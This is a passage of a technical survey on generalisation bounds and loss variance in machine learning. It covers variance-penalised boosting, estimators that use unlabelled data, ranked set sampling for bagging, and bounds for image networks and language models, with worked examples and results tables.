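where the bracket is the variance of the observed losses and λ is on a different scale from before.

At λ = 0 this is AdaBoost. At λ = 1 the two terms in R̂(f)² cancel, leaving the average of e^(−2y·f(x)). That is AdaBoost's objective for a classifier with doubled scores, and doubling the scores does not change any prediction. So the penalty does not change the predictions at λ = 0 or λ = 1, and any gain must come from other values.

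EBBoost has to evaluate every possible weak learner in every round, because its objective does not translate into weights for individual examples. This is practical for decision stumps, which split the data on a single feature, but not for full decision trees. Shivaswamy and Jebara, in *Variance Penalizing AdaBoost*, removed the limitation with a second algorithm, VadaBoost. It minimises an upper bound on the objective that does yield individual weights. If wᵢ is AdaBoost's weight for example i, the new weight is

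uᵢ = λ·n·wᵢ² + (1 − λ)·wᵢ.

The price is at most about twice as many rounds as AdaBoost if all weak learners have the same error rate.

They tested the algorithms on 18 data sets, each with 50 random splits into training, validation and test data, and chose λ on the validation data. The table gives test errors in per cent for six of the data sets.

| Data set | AdaBoost, stumps | EBBoost, stumps | VadaBoost, stumps | AdaBoost, trees | VadaBoost, trees |
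|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 5.90 | 5.64 | 5.78 | 6.14 | 5.76 |
| Wisc | 5.32 | 4.38 | 5.00 | 4.61 | 4.18 |
| Splice | 8.83 | 8.33 | 8.48 | 4.02 | 3.67 |
| Waveform | 10.99 | 10.96 | 10.75 | 11.09 | 10.59 |
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 4.45 | 4.12 | 4.32 | 1.89 | 1.72 |
| Image | 3.37 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 1.93 | 1.98 |

With stumps, EBBoost had a lower error than AdaBoost on 17 of the 18 data sets and tied on the other. With trees, VadaBoost was better on 15, tied on two and was slightly worse on Image. The gains were small, with a median of about 0.2 percentage points in both comparisons.

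Part of EBBoost's gain over AdaBoost may come from having a parameter to tune, which AdaBoost lacks. RQP-Boost, a boosting method with a different kind of regularisation and also one tuned parameter, beat EBBoost on six of the 18 data sets. The bound that motivates the penalty does not strictly apply, because the exponential loss is unbounded. Shivaswamy and Jebara argue that boosting usually runs for a limited number of rounds with small steps, which keeps the scores small.

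That reply does not carry over to neural networks. *PENEX* (2025) trains deep networks with an exponential loss inspired by AdaBoost, and the scores grew without limit when there was no penalty or constraint. *PENEX* adds a penalty that stabilises training, but it is not a penalty on the variance. The method often did better than other regularisation methods, for example on CIFAR-100 images. It helped little on the much larger ImageNet, but neither did other regularisers. These results show that an exponential loss can work in deep networks, but not whether penalising its variance would help.

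### Better estimates from unlabelled data

The other approach is to find a less noisy estimate of R(f) without changing σ²(f). Hirose and colleagues do this with unlabelled examples, which are often much cheaper to collect than labelled ones. They assume that the share of each class in the population is known.

A spam filter shows why unlabelled data help. Suppose 30% of messages are spam, and a fixed filter flags 32% of a very large unlabelled collection. False alarms then outnumber missed spam by 2% of all messages. The error rate is the sum of these two kinds of error as shares of all messages, so it is enough to estimate one share from labelled data. The labelled spam gives one estimate of the error rate, and the other labelled messages give a second. Averaging the two with suitable weights gives the smallest variance.

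The general method works for any loss and any number of classes. For each label j, it computes the average loss on the unlabelled inputs as if they all had label j. It then does the same for the labelled inputs of each class and averages the results, weighted by the class shares. Both calculations estimate the same quantity, so their difference D_j has expected value zero. For a fixed classifier, adding any multiple of D_j to the ordinary estimate keeps it unbiased but changes its variance. The variance is a quadratic function of the multiples, so the multiples that minimise it solve a system of linear equations.

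The formulas are simple for two classes with an unlimited supply of unlabelled data. Let w₁ and w₂ be the squared share of each class divided by its number of labelled examples. Suppose also that the losses vary equally in both classes, and let r be the correlation between an input's loss under one label and its loss under the other. From the minimum variance that Hirose and colleagues derive, the ratio of the new variance to the ordinary one is

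2(1 − r)·w₁w₂/(w₁ + w₂)².

For the 0-1 loss, r is −1, because a prediction that is right under one label is wrong under the other. With equal numbers of labelled examples from each class, the ratio is then 1 when the class shares are equal, so unlabelled data do not help, and 0.52 when the shares are 30% and 70%. The logistic loss has r above −1, so it allows some reduction even when the class shares are equal.

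Hirose and colleagues checked this by training a logistic regression model, holding it fixed, and estimating its expected loss 5,000 times from fresh samples of 30 labelled examples per class and up to 1,000 unlabelled ones. With balanced classes, the logistic loss and 1,000 unlabelled examples, the variance of their estimate was 0.883 times that of the ordinary estimate. Using 13% more labelled data would give the same reduction, which lowers the standard deviation by 6%. An older method for two classes, which uses only one of the differences D₁ and D₂ at a time, reached 0.953. Their method reduced the variance much more when the class shares were unequal.

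Their bound on the excess risk contains the largest variance over a cover of the class, so a less noisy estimate should also help training. They tested this with neural networks, recomputing the best multiples during training from a small validation set. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent for some settings, averaged over 30 runs. FixMatch trains a network on its own confident predictions for unlabelled data.

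| Task | Labelled examples | Labelled data only | Hirose and colleagues | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 against 9 | 15 + 45 | 92.0 | 94.7 | 98.9 |
| MNIST, ten digits, very unequal numbers | 500 | 77.3 | 81.7 | 94.7 |
| MNIST, ten digits, equal numbers | 500 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 96.8 |
| Shuttle, equal numbers | 70 | 94.3 | 96.7 | not tested |
| Covertype, equal numbers | 140 | 56.5 | 55.0 | not tested |
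| Adult | 30 + 30 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 78.0 |
| Credit default | 100 + 100 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 70.2 |

Their method was more accurate than training on the labelled data alone in 20 of 24 two-class settings and 18 of 28 settings with more classes, though many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. It gave no gain in three of the four Credit settings, or on Covertype and the ten MNIST digits with equal numbers of labelled examples per class. On the ten digits, it helped only when these numbers were very unequal, which is where the theory predicts the largest reduction in variance. In distinguishing 4 from 9, it also helped with equal numbers, for example raising the accuracy from 94.1% to 95.6% with 30 labelled examples of each digit.

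FixMatch was far better on MNIST, where slightly distorted copies of an image keep their label and the digits form clear clusters. On the tables of personal and financial data, it did worse than training on the labelled data alone. The variance-based method rarely does much harm because it makes no assumption about the shape of the data.

Lower variance does not explain all of the gain. The new estimate contains subtractions, so training a flexible network can push parts of it below zero, although the quantities they estimate are never negative. Hirose and colleagues therefore replace negative parts with zero, which makes the estimate biased. On MNIST, with 500 labelled examples divided very unevenly among the classes, leaving out this correction lowered the accuracy from about 81% to 74.9%, which is worse than using the labelled data alone. Training can therefore produce a poor classifier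 even when the estimate is unbiased and has low variance for every fixed classifier.

### Ranked set sampling

Li and colleagues also aim for a less noisy empirical loss, but without extra data. They draw the training sets for bagging by ranked set sampling instead of ordinary bootstrap sampling. Agricultural researchers devised ranked set sampling to estimate pasture yields, because measuring a plot took a lot of work but ranking a few plots by eye was easy.

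One round of the procedure draws K² examples from the training set without replacement and divides them at random into K groups of K. It sorts each group by some criterion, then takes the smallest example from the first group, the second smallest from the second group, and so on up to the largest from the last group. Each round yields K examples, so about n/K rounds produce a training set of the original size, n. Li and colleagues set K to the square root of n, rounded down, and base the sorting on how strongly each feature correlates with the label.

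In their Cardiotocography data, 70% of the 2,126 examples are used for training, so n = 1,488 and K = 38. Each round uses 1,444 examples to select 38, and 39 rounds give a training set of 1,482.

For a fixed classifier, the variance of the empirical loss on a ranked sample is

σ²(f)/n − (1/n)·(variance of the K rank means),

where the rank mean for position r is the expected loss of the example in position r of a sorted group. Ranked sampling fixes how many examples come from each position, so differences between positions no longer add noise. The variation within each position remains.

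The reduction in variance depends on how well the sorting criterion predicts the loss. If the loss is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the sorting matches the order of the losses exactly, K = 2 reduces the variance by a third and K = 38 by 95%. If the criterion is unrelated to the loss, all rank means are equal and the variance stays the same. Sorting takes place before training, when the network's losses do not yet exist, so the size of the reduction has to be measured experimentally.

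Li and colleagues also give explicit formulas for the exponential and logistic losses, assuming that every score is exactly +1 or −1. The loss then takes only two values, so the formulas are in effect about the error rate.

### The accuracy gains

The experiments use 13 data sets, including image features that a pretrained vision transformer computed from CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues randomly split each data set 30 times into 70% training and 30% test data, and combined the predictions of 31, 41 or 51 small networks. The next table gives the test accuracy in per cent on some of the data sets, for the exponential loss and 31 voting networks. The single network is their plain baseline.

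| Data set | Examples | Single network | Ordinary bagging | Ranked set sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 478 | 76.6 | 76.1 | 78.7 |
| Energy | 768 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 87.7 |
| Cardiotocography | 2,126 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 91.3 |
| Waveform | 5,000 | 84.5 | 85.7 | 86.8 |
| Magic | 19,020 | 85.6 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10 features | 60,000 | 87.4 | 87.9 | 88.0 |

Ranked set sampling beat ordinary bagging on all 13 data sets. The gain was more than two percentage points on every data set with fewer than 2,000 examples and less than half a point on every one with more than 7,000. The 30 splits overlap heavily, so significance tests that treat them as independent give p-values that are too small. Still, if the two methods were equally good, one of them would win on all 13 data sets in only about one of every 4,000 such comparisons.

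Li and colleagues did not measure the variance of the loss, which is supposed to explain these gains. They report accuracy, F1 scores (which combine precision and recall), running time and memory use. Their closest evidence is a plot of how accuracy varies between splits on five data sets, and they describe the two methods as comparably stable. This is weak evidence either way, because the limited size of the test set alone makes accuracy on Cardiotocography vary by about 1.1 percentage points.

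### What resampling can remove

The variance formula for ranked sampling assumes that each ranked set is a fresh draw from the distribution. In the experiments, every set comes from the same training sample, which limits how much any resampling scheme can achieve.

Let R̂\*(f) be the average loss of a fixed classifier on a resample, and R̂(f) its average loss on the original n examples. The error of the resampled average splits into two parts:

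R̂\*(f) − R(f) = [R̂\*(f) − R̂(f)] + [R̂(f) − R(f)].

Both ordinary bootstrap samples and ranked samples select every training example equally often on average. Once the original sample is given, the first bracket therefore has mean zero and the second is a fixed number. The product of the two brackets then averages to zero, so their variances add up:

Var(R̂\*(f)) = σ²(f)/n + (average variance due to resampling).

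A better resampling scheme can reduce only the variance that resampling adds. For an ordinary bootstrap sample of size n, the added variance is almost exactly σ²(f)/n, so the total is about 2σ²(f)/n. In the running example, the standard deviation of the empirical loss is 0.0010 on the original sample and 0.0014 on a bootstrap sample. Even a perfect scheme would only bring it back to 0.0010, which using the original sample already achieves. Unlabelled data can take the variance below σ²(f)/n because they contain information that the labelled sample lacks.

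Averaging over an ensemble already removes most of the resampling noise. If we average the loss of a fixed classifier over 51 independent bootstrap samples, the variance from resampling falls to 1/51 of its size, and the total variance is 2% above σ²(f)/n. Ranked sampling could remove at most that 2%.

Given the decomposition, the bound is a poor explanation of the accuracy gains. For a single resample in the running example, a perfect scheme would lower the variance term σ/√n from 0.0014 to 0.0010. Because the McDiarmid term is at least 0.0122, this lowers the Lipschitz–McDiarmid–Jensen bound by only about 3%. The bound also covers only fixed classifiers, while each network in the ensemble is trained on its own resample.

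The accuracy results also conflict with the explanation that less noise in the empirical loss improves accuracy. If that were the reason, training on the full sample would work best, because it has no resampling noise. But the single network, presumably trained this way, was less accurate than the ranked ensemble on all 13 data sets. Bagging doubles the variance of the empirical loss that each network is trained on, yet it often improves the combined prediction because averaging many networks reduces the prediction variance that Breiman described.

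Ranked sampling may still help through the same route, for example if more evenly spread training sets make the individual networks better or their errors less alike. On Cardiotocography, a ranked training set and a bootstrap sample both contain about 63% of the distinct training examples, so ranked sampling does not give each network more of the data. The sorting step may also improve accuracy by itself, since Li and colleagues describe it as giving priority to the most discriminative features. Separating these explanations would require measuring, under both sampling schemes, the accuracy of the individual networks, how often they disagree, and the variance of the loss of a fixed network.

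## How large the bounds are for neural networks

The Lipschitz–McDiarmid–Jensen bound contains the range M of the loss, which for a neural network depends on how large the scores can get. Bounds computed from a network's weights are often vacuous, meaning that their upper limit on the error rate is 100% or more.

### Score bounds and Lipschitz constants

Each layer of a simple network multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function, such as ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero. The matrix multiplies the vector's length by at most a factor called the matrix's spectral norm, and ReLU never makes a vector longer. The score is therefore at most the length of the input times the product of the spectral norms. The product of the spectral norms also limits how fast the score can change with the input, so it is a Lipschitz constant of the network.

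Suppose a network has five layers, each with spectral norm 3, and its inputs are images with Euclidean norm at most 28. The score bound B is then 28 × 3⁵ = 6,804. For the logistic loss with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the McDiarmid term is 83 using the true range of the loss and 167 using the bound 2LB on that range. The loss at score zero is 0.693.

The product is so large because it describes the worst case, in which each layer's largest stretch falls on the direction that the previous layer stretched most. For example, one layer might multiply the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each has spectral norm 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input with non-negative coordinates unchanged. Nine such pairs make an 18-layer network with a true Lipschitz constant of 1 and a product of 10¹⁸.

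Training makes the problem worse because cross-entropy, the multi-class version of the logistic loss, keeps falling as the scores grow, even after the network classifies every training example correctly, so the weights grow too. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) computes a norm-based bound for two ordinary networks. For a small network on MNIST digits, the bound on the error rate is 3.14 × 10⁸%, and the test error is 0.50%. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 photographs, the bound is 3.80 × 10²¹% and the test error is 5.84%.

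A local estimate is much smaller. A ReLU network is linear around almost any input, so its gradient there is the exact local slope. In the 18-layer example, no local slope exceeds 1. However, McDiarmid's inequality requires a limit on the change between any two examples, however far apart, and slopes measured at the training inputs do not provide one. For the same reason, the largest score in the sample is not a valid B.

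Clipping the scores solves this part of the problem. If we replace every score above 10 with 10 and every score below −10 with −10, no prediction changes, the logistic loss has range 10, and the McDiarmid term is 0.122 for any weights. For several classes, Bazinet and colleagues mix the predicted probabilities with a small share α of the uniform distribution. With α = 0.001 and ten classes, every probability is at least 0.0001, so the cross-entropy is at most 9.21. Mixing raises the loss on any example by at most 0.001.

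The clipped loss still has a Lipschitz constant of 10,000, the steepness of −ln p at p = 0.0001. One of Bazinet and colleagues' bounds multiplies this constant by a limit on how much two models disagree. With 10,000 unlabelled examples and δ = 0.01, the resulting term is 9.2 even if the models agree on every input, which is as large as the loss can get. Bazinet and colleagues therefore bound the cross-entropy using the range of the loss instead of its Lipschitz constant.

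### Networks that fit random labels

Clipping makes M small, but a bound for a trained network also needs a class term, and for large networks this term is close to its maximum. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this by training standard networks on images with random labels, without changing the network, its size or the training settings.

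An Inception network with 1,649,402 weights reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 when the labels were random. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing among the ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and over a million training images, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

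A network class that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity near 1, so for the 0-1 loss the class term allows a gap of 100 percentage points. Uniform stability cannot help either, because it is a worst case over all training sets and does not depend on the actual labels. Any bound that depends only on the class, the training algorithm and n is the same for CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels. It must be at least 90 points to cover the gap with random labels, although the gap with true labels is 14.

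Regularisation does not explain the difference. Training on randomly cropped images raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.31%, but the network generalised well without cropping. On ImageNet, the network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with regularisation.

Both CIFAR-10 networks classify every training image correctly, so the variance of the loss on the training set, V_n, is zero for both and does not distinguish them either.

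*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a simple class would have failed to fit the random labels, which counts against the proposed explanation that training only ever reaches a simple part of the class. This argument does not rule out measures that depend on the data, because the same algorithm may find a simple network for true labels and a complicated one for random labels.

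Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured one such property in *Escaping Parameter Space*. They checked whether images have the same label when a network computes similar vectors for them just before its final layer. They then trained six-layer networks on images of house numbers with a penalty that pushed the vectors of same-class images apart. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from random guessing.

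Random labels can also be used to test new bounds. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report bounds between 30% and 56% for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks. Their method divides the input space into 200 regions and adds a term to the training error that depends on how the training images are spread over the regions. With randomly placed regions, this term is 36.65 percentage points for every network.

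Changing the labels does not move any image to another region. For the network that fitted 95.20% of the random ImageNet labels, the theorem would therefore give an upper bound of 41.5% on the error rate, but the true rate is 99.9%. Like Li and colleagues, Than and Phan treat the trained network as if it were fixed in their proof.

### Limits on uniform bounds and on tight measures

Uniform convergence can fail to give a useful bound even when the class is restricted to the networks that training produces on the true data, which is a natural reply to the random-label result. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs problems in which every classifier that gradient descent produces has a test error below some small ε, but any two-sided uniform bound over those classifiers is larger than 1 − ε.

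A simplified linear example shows how this happens. Each input consists of one signal coordinate, equal to the label times 0.00707, and a noise vector of length 1 in a random direction in a million dimensions. With n = 10,000 training examples, one step of gradient descent from zero weights gives the weight vector w = Σ yᵢxᵢ, up to a constant factor. On a new input, the signal contributes 0.5 to the margin and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the error rate is about 3 in ten million.

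Each training example also has a contribution of 1 from its own noise, because w contains that noise vector. Reversing all the noise vectors in the sample, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a mirrored sample that is exactly as likely as the original. On this mirrored sample, the classifier trained on the original has margins near 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and misclassifies nearly every example. If a uniform bound holds with probability 0.95, it holds for both samples with probability at least 0.90. The classifier's empirical error on the mirrored sample is nearly 100% and its expected error is near zero, so the bound must be close to 1.

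In this example the empirical loss exceeds the expected loss, so the argument does not directly limit bounds on G⁺, which concern the opposite direction. It does apply to the Rademacher bound, because that bound has the same class term in both directions.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that uniform bounds may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. In 2020, Jeffrey Negrea and co-authors instead applied the uniform bound to a simpler surrogate and then compared the trained classifier with that surrogate. In the linear example, a surrogate that kept only the signal weight would make no errors on either sample.

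*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that when a network has far more weights than training examples, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained classifier can be uniformly tight. A uniformly tight bound is one that is close to the expected loss for every learning algorithm and every distribution.

Suppose a classifier fits its 10,000 training examples perfectly. Its predictions could also be correct on all other examples, or the labels of those examples could be coin tosses. The training set and classifier are the same in both cases, so the bound is too. But the error rates are 0 and about 0.5, so the bound must be off by at least about 0.25 in one case.

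A bound that also depends on the learning algorithm cannot be uniformly tight if the algorithm learns well on certain distributions. These results do not rule out a bound that is tight for one algorithm on the data of interest, or one that uses additional data.

Many of the complexity measures that appear in bounds do not even rank networks correctly. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) cites a large comparison by Yiding Jiang and co-authors in which many such measures were negatively correlated with generalisation.

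### Useful bounds for image networks

The first useful bounds for deep networks came from PAC-Bayes. Göring and colleagues list a 2017 result by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, which bounds the error on MNIST at about 17% when the test error is about 2.5%. By 2021, María Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors had a bound of 2.3% for a test error of 1.4%.

These bounds apply only to the average over networks with random noise in their weights, as Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) stress in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*. The noise can also greatly reduce accuracy. In one test by Göring and colleagues, a small amount of weight noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 67%, while a nearest-neighbour rule on its internal vectors still reached 84%.

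Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of the original network by using a surrogate network whose error is easier to bound. If the two networks disagree on a fraction D of inputs, the original's error rate is at most the surrogate's plus D. Estimating D requires only unlabelled data that neither network was trained on. The table gives their upper bounds on the original network's error in per cent, at δ = 0.01.

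| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights (PAC-Bayes) | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| Heavily compressed network | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| Network trained on a random subset | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Test error of the original network | 0.50 | 5.84 |

For the compressed network on CIFAR-10, the bound on the surrogate's own error is 20.15%, and the disagreement adds 14.9 points. The random subset gives the tightest bound because the surrogate is not trained on the rest of the training data, which serves as its held-out sample.

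Göring and colleagues use the nearest-neighbour rule in place of a surrogate. They retrain the network as in five-fold cross-validation, leaving out one fold each time. On each omitted fold, they measure how often the rule is wrong and how often it disagrees with the retrained network. On unlabelled data, they measure how often the retrained and original networks disagree. The sum of the upper limits on these three rates bounds the error of the original network.

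For ResNet-50 at a total δ of 0.05, the bound is 12.4% on CIFAR-10, where the test error is 4.3%, and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, where the test error is 19.4%. The method needs a network that learns well and consistently. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the three limits are 43.7%, 20.2% and 35.4%, which add up to 99.3%, although the test error is 37.1%.

The variance of the loss affects the bounds from these two methods only through the binomial or kl inequalities they use. Each disagreement or error is either 0 or 1, so its variance is low when the rate is near 0 or 1, and the inequalities are tighter there.

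### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the cross-entropy of each prediction, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units) or bits. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a bound with an explicit variance term. Its main input is the complexity C, roughly the number of bits needed to store the model, times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the gap is at most

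C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + (loss from storing the weights with fewer bits).

Here Σ measures how far the observed losses are from the losses expected under the model. Like the sample variance, it can be computed from the training data.

Finzi and colleagues give a typical case with one weight per 20 tokens, 3 bits per weight, V = 50,000 and Σ = 0.1. C is then 0.104, and the terms are as follows.

| Term | Nats per token |
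|---|---|
| Range, C·ln V | 1.12 |
| Variance, Σ·√C | 0.03 |
| Smoothing, √(2C) | 0.46 |
| Storing weights with fewer bits | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.71 |

The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound on the expected loss is about 3.7. A model that guesses uniformly has a loss of 10.8, so the bound is far from vacuous. The variance term is only 2% of the gap between the bound and the training loss. The curve fitted to the Pythia family of open models gives a larger Σ, about 0.39 for a billion weights, which raises the term to 0.12 nats, or 7% of the gap.

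The variance matters more than these shares suggest. An earlier bound used the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, whose main term is ln V·√(C/2), or 2.47 nats in this example. The variance-sensitive inequality replaces that term with the first two terms of the table, which sum to 1.16 nats, or 1.25 with the larger Σ. As with Bernstein's inequality, when the variance is small, the range's contribution scales with C instead of √C.

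The result applies to a compressed and smoothed version of the model. It bounds the average loss on a newly drawn next token when the contexts come from the training texts, so it does not cover entirely new documents.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity through a dictionary of the model's internal features instead of its weights. With 200,000 samples, its bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits per token, compared with a training loss of 7.37 and a random-guessing loss of 15.62. For Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, the training loss is 6.43 and the random-guessing loss is 17.97. With only 32,000 samples, the GPT-2 bound is 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it exceeds the random-guessing loss.

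Bounds can be tighter for fine-tuning, because only the change to the model counts towards the complexity. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied models with billions of weights that learn from automatically checked answers, for example in mathematics and programming. They trained a strong model, trained a second to imitate it through a very small adapter, and then rounded the adapter's numbers. These steps kept 84% to 97% of the strong model's performance, and the guaranteed accuracy was within 6% to 11% of the measured accuracy.

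With n prompts and many generated answers to each, their penalty for an update of c bits is close to the range of the reward times

√((c·ln 2 + 2·ln c + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

For 100 bits, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.064. It does not depend on the variance, so it would be the same if every answer earned the same reward. The bound also requires the original model to be independent of the sampled prompts, so the guarantee does not hold if those prompts were in its pre-training data.

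The same arithmetic applies to choosing a prompt for a model whose weights stay fixed. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that the number of possible prompts makes bounds with an uninformative prior vacuous for small samples. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000²⁰ possible 20-token prompts, so with 100 labelled examples the one-sided Hoeffding limit with a union bound is 1.05. If a prior fixed in advance, such as a language model's distribution over prompts, gives the selected prompt probability e^(−40), the limit falls to 0.46.

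### Held-out data

None of these methods is needed if there are labelled data not used in training, because the bounds for a fixed classifier then apply. For image networks, the table compares the best of the bounds above with one-sided bounds computed from 10,000 held-out labelled examples, assuming that each network's error on those examples equals its reported test error. All figures except δ are in per cent.

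| Network and data | δ | Test error | Best bound above | Hoeffding, held-out | Maurer and Pontil, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.79 | 2.02 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 5.84 | 17.36 | 7.36 | 6.73 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 4.3 | 12.4 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 19.4 | 44.6 | 20.6 | 20.6 |

On MNIST, using the variance reduces the margin added to the test error from 1.52 points to 0.35. Without the variance, the held-out bound would be worse than the surrogate bound. On CIFAR-100, the error rate is so high that using the variance does not tighten the bound.

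Göring and colleagues use 10,000 unlabelled test images for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Labelling those images would lower the bound from 12.4% to 4.9%. The looser bounds are useful when labels are scarce or when the aim is to find which property of a network makes it generalise.

Göring and colleagues also tested the fixed case with networks pre-trained on other data. Without training the networks further, they applied the nearest-neighbour rule to their internal vectors, using 80% of the new data as labelled examples and the remaining 20% for evaluation. The amount the bound adds to the measured error follows the variance of the 0-1 loss. It was 0.5 percentage points at an error rate of 0.9%, 2.5 points at 63.3% and 0.4 points at 99.0%.

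The allowance was about 5.5 points for most networks on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images, compared with about 2.2 on the original ImageNet. The smaller sample explains the increase, which Göring and colleagues attribute to the harder data. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, so the evaluation used about 2,000, compared with 10,000 for the original ImageNet. At that size, their formula gives 5.5 points for an error rate of 37.5%.

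Holding out data does the most harm when there are few examples. Gorriz considers medical studies in which a training split might miss a rare group of patients, and compares cross-validation with a method that trains on the full sample and adds a correction to the training error. In simulations, the corrected training error could give a tighter limit than cross-validation in small samples with several sub-populations, but this advantage disappeared as the sample grew. Because the corrected training error uses the same data to fit and evaluate the classifier, Gorriz also includes a uniform bound over all linear classifiers as a conservative reference.
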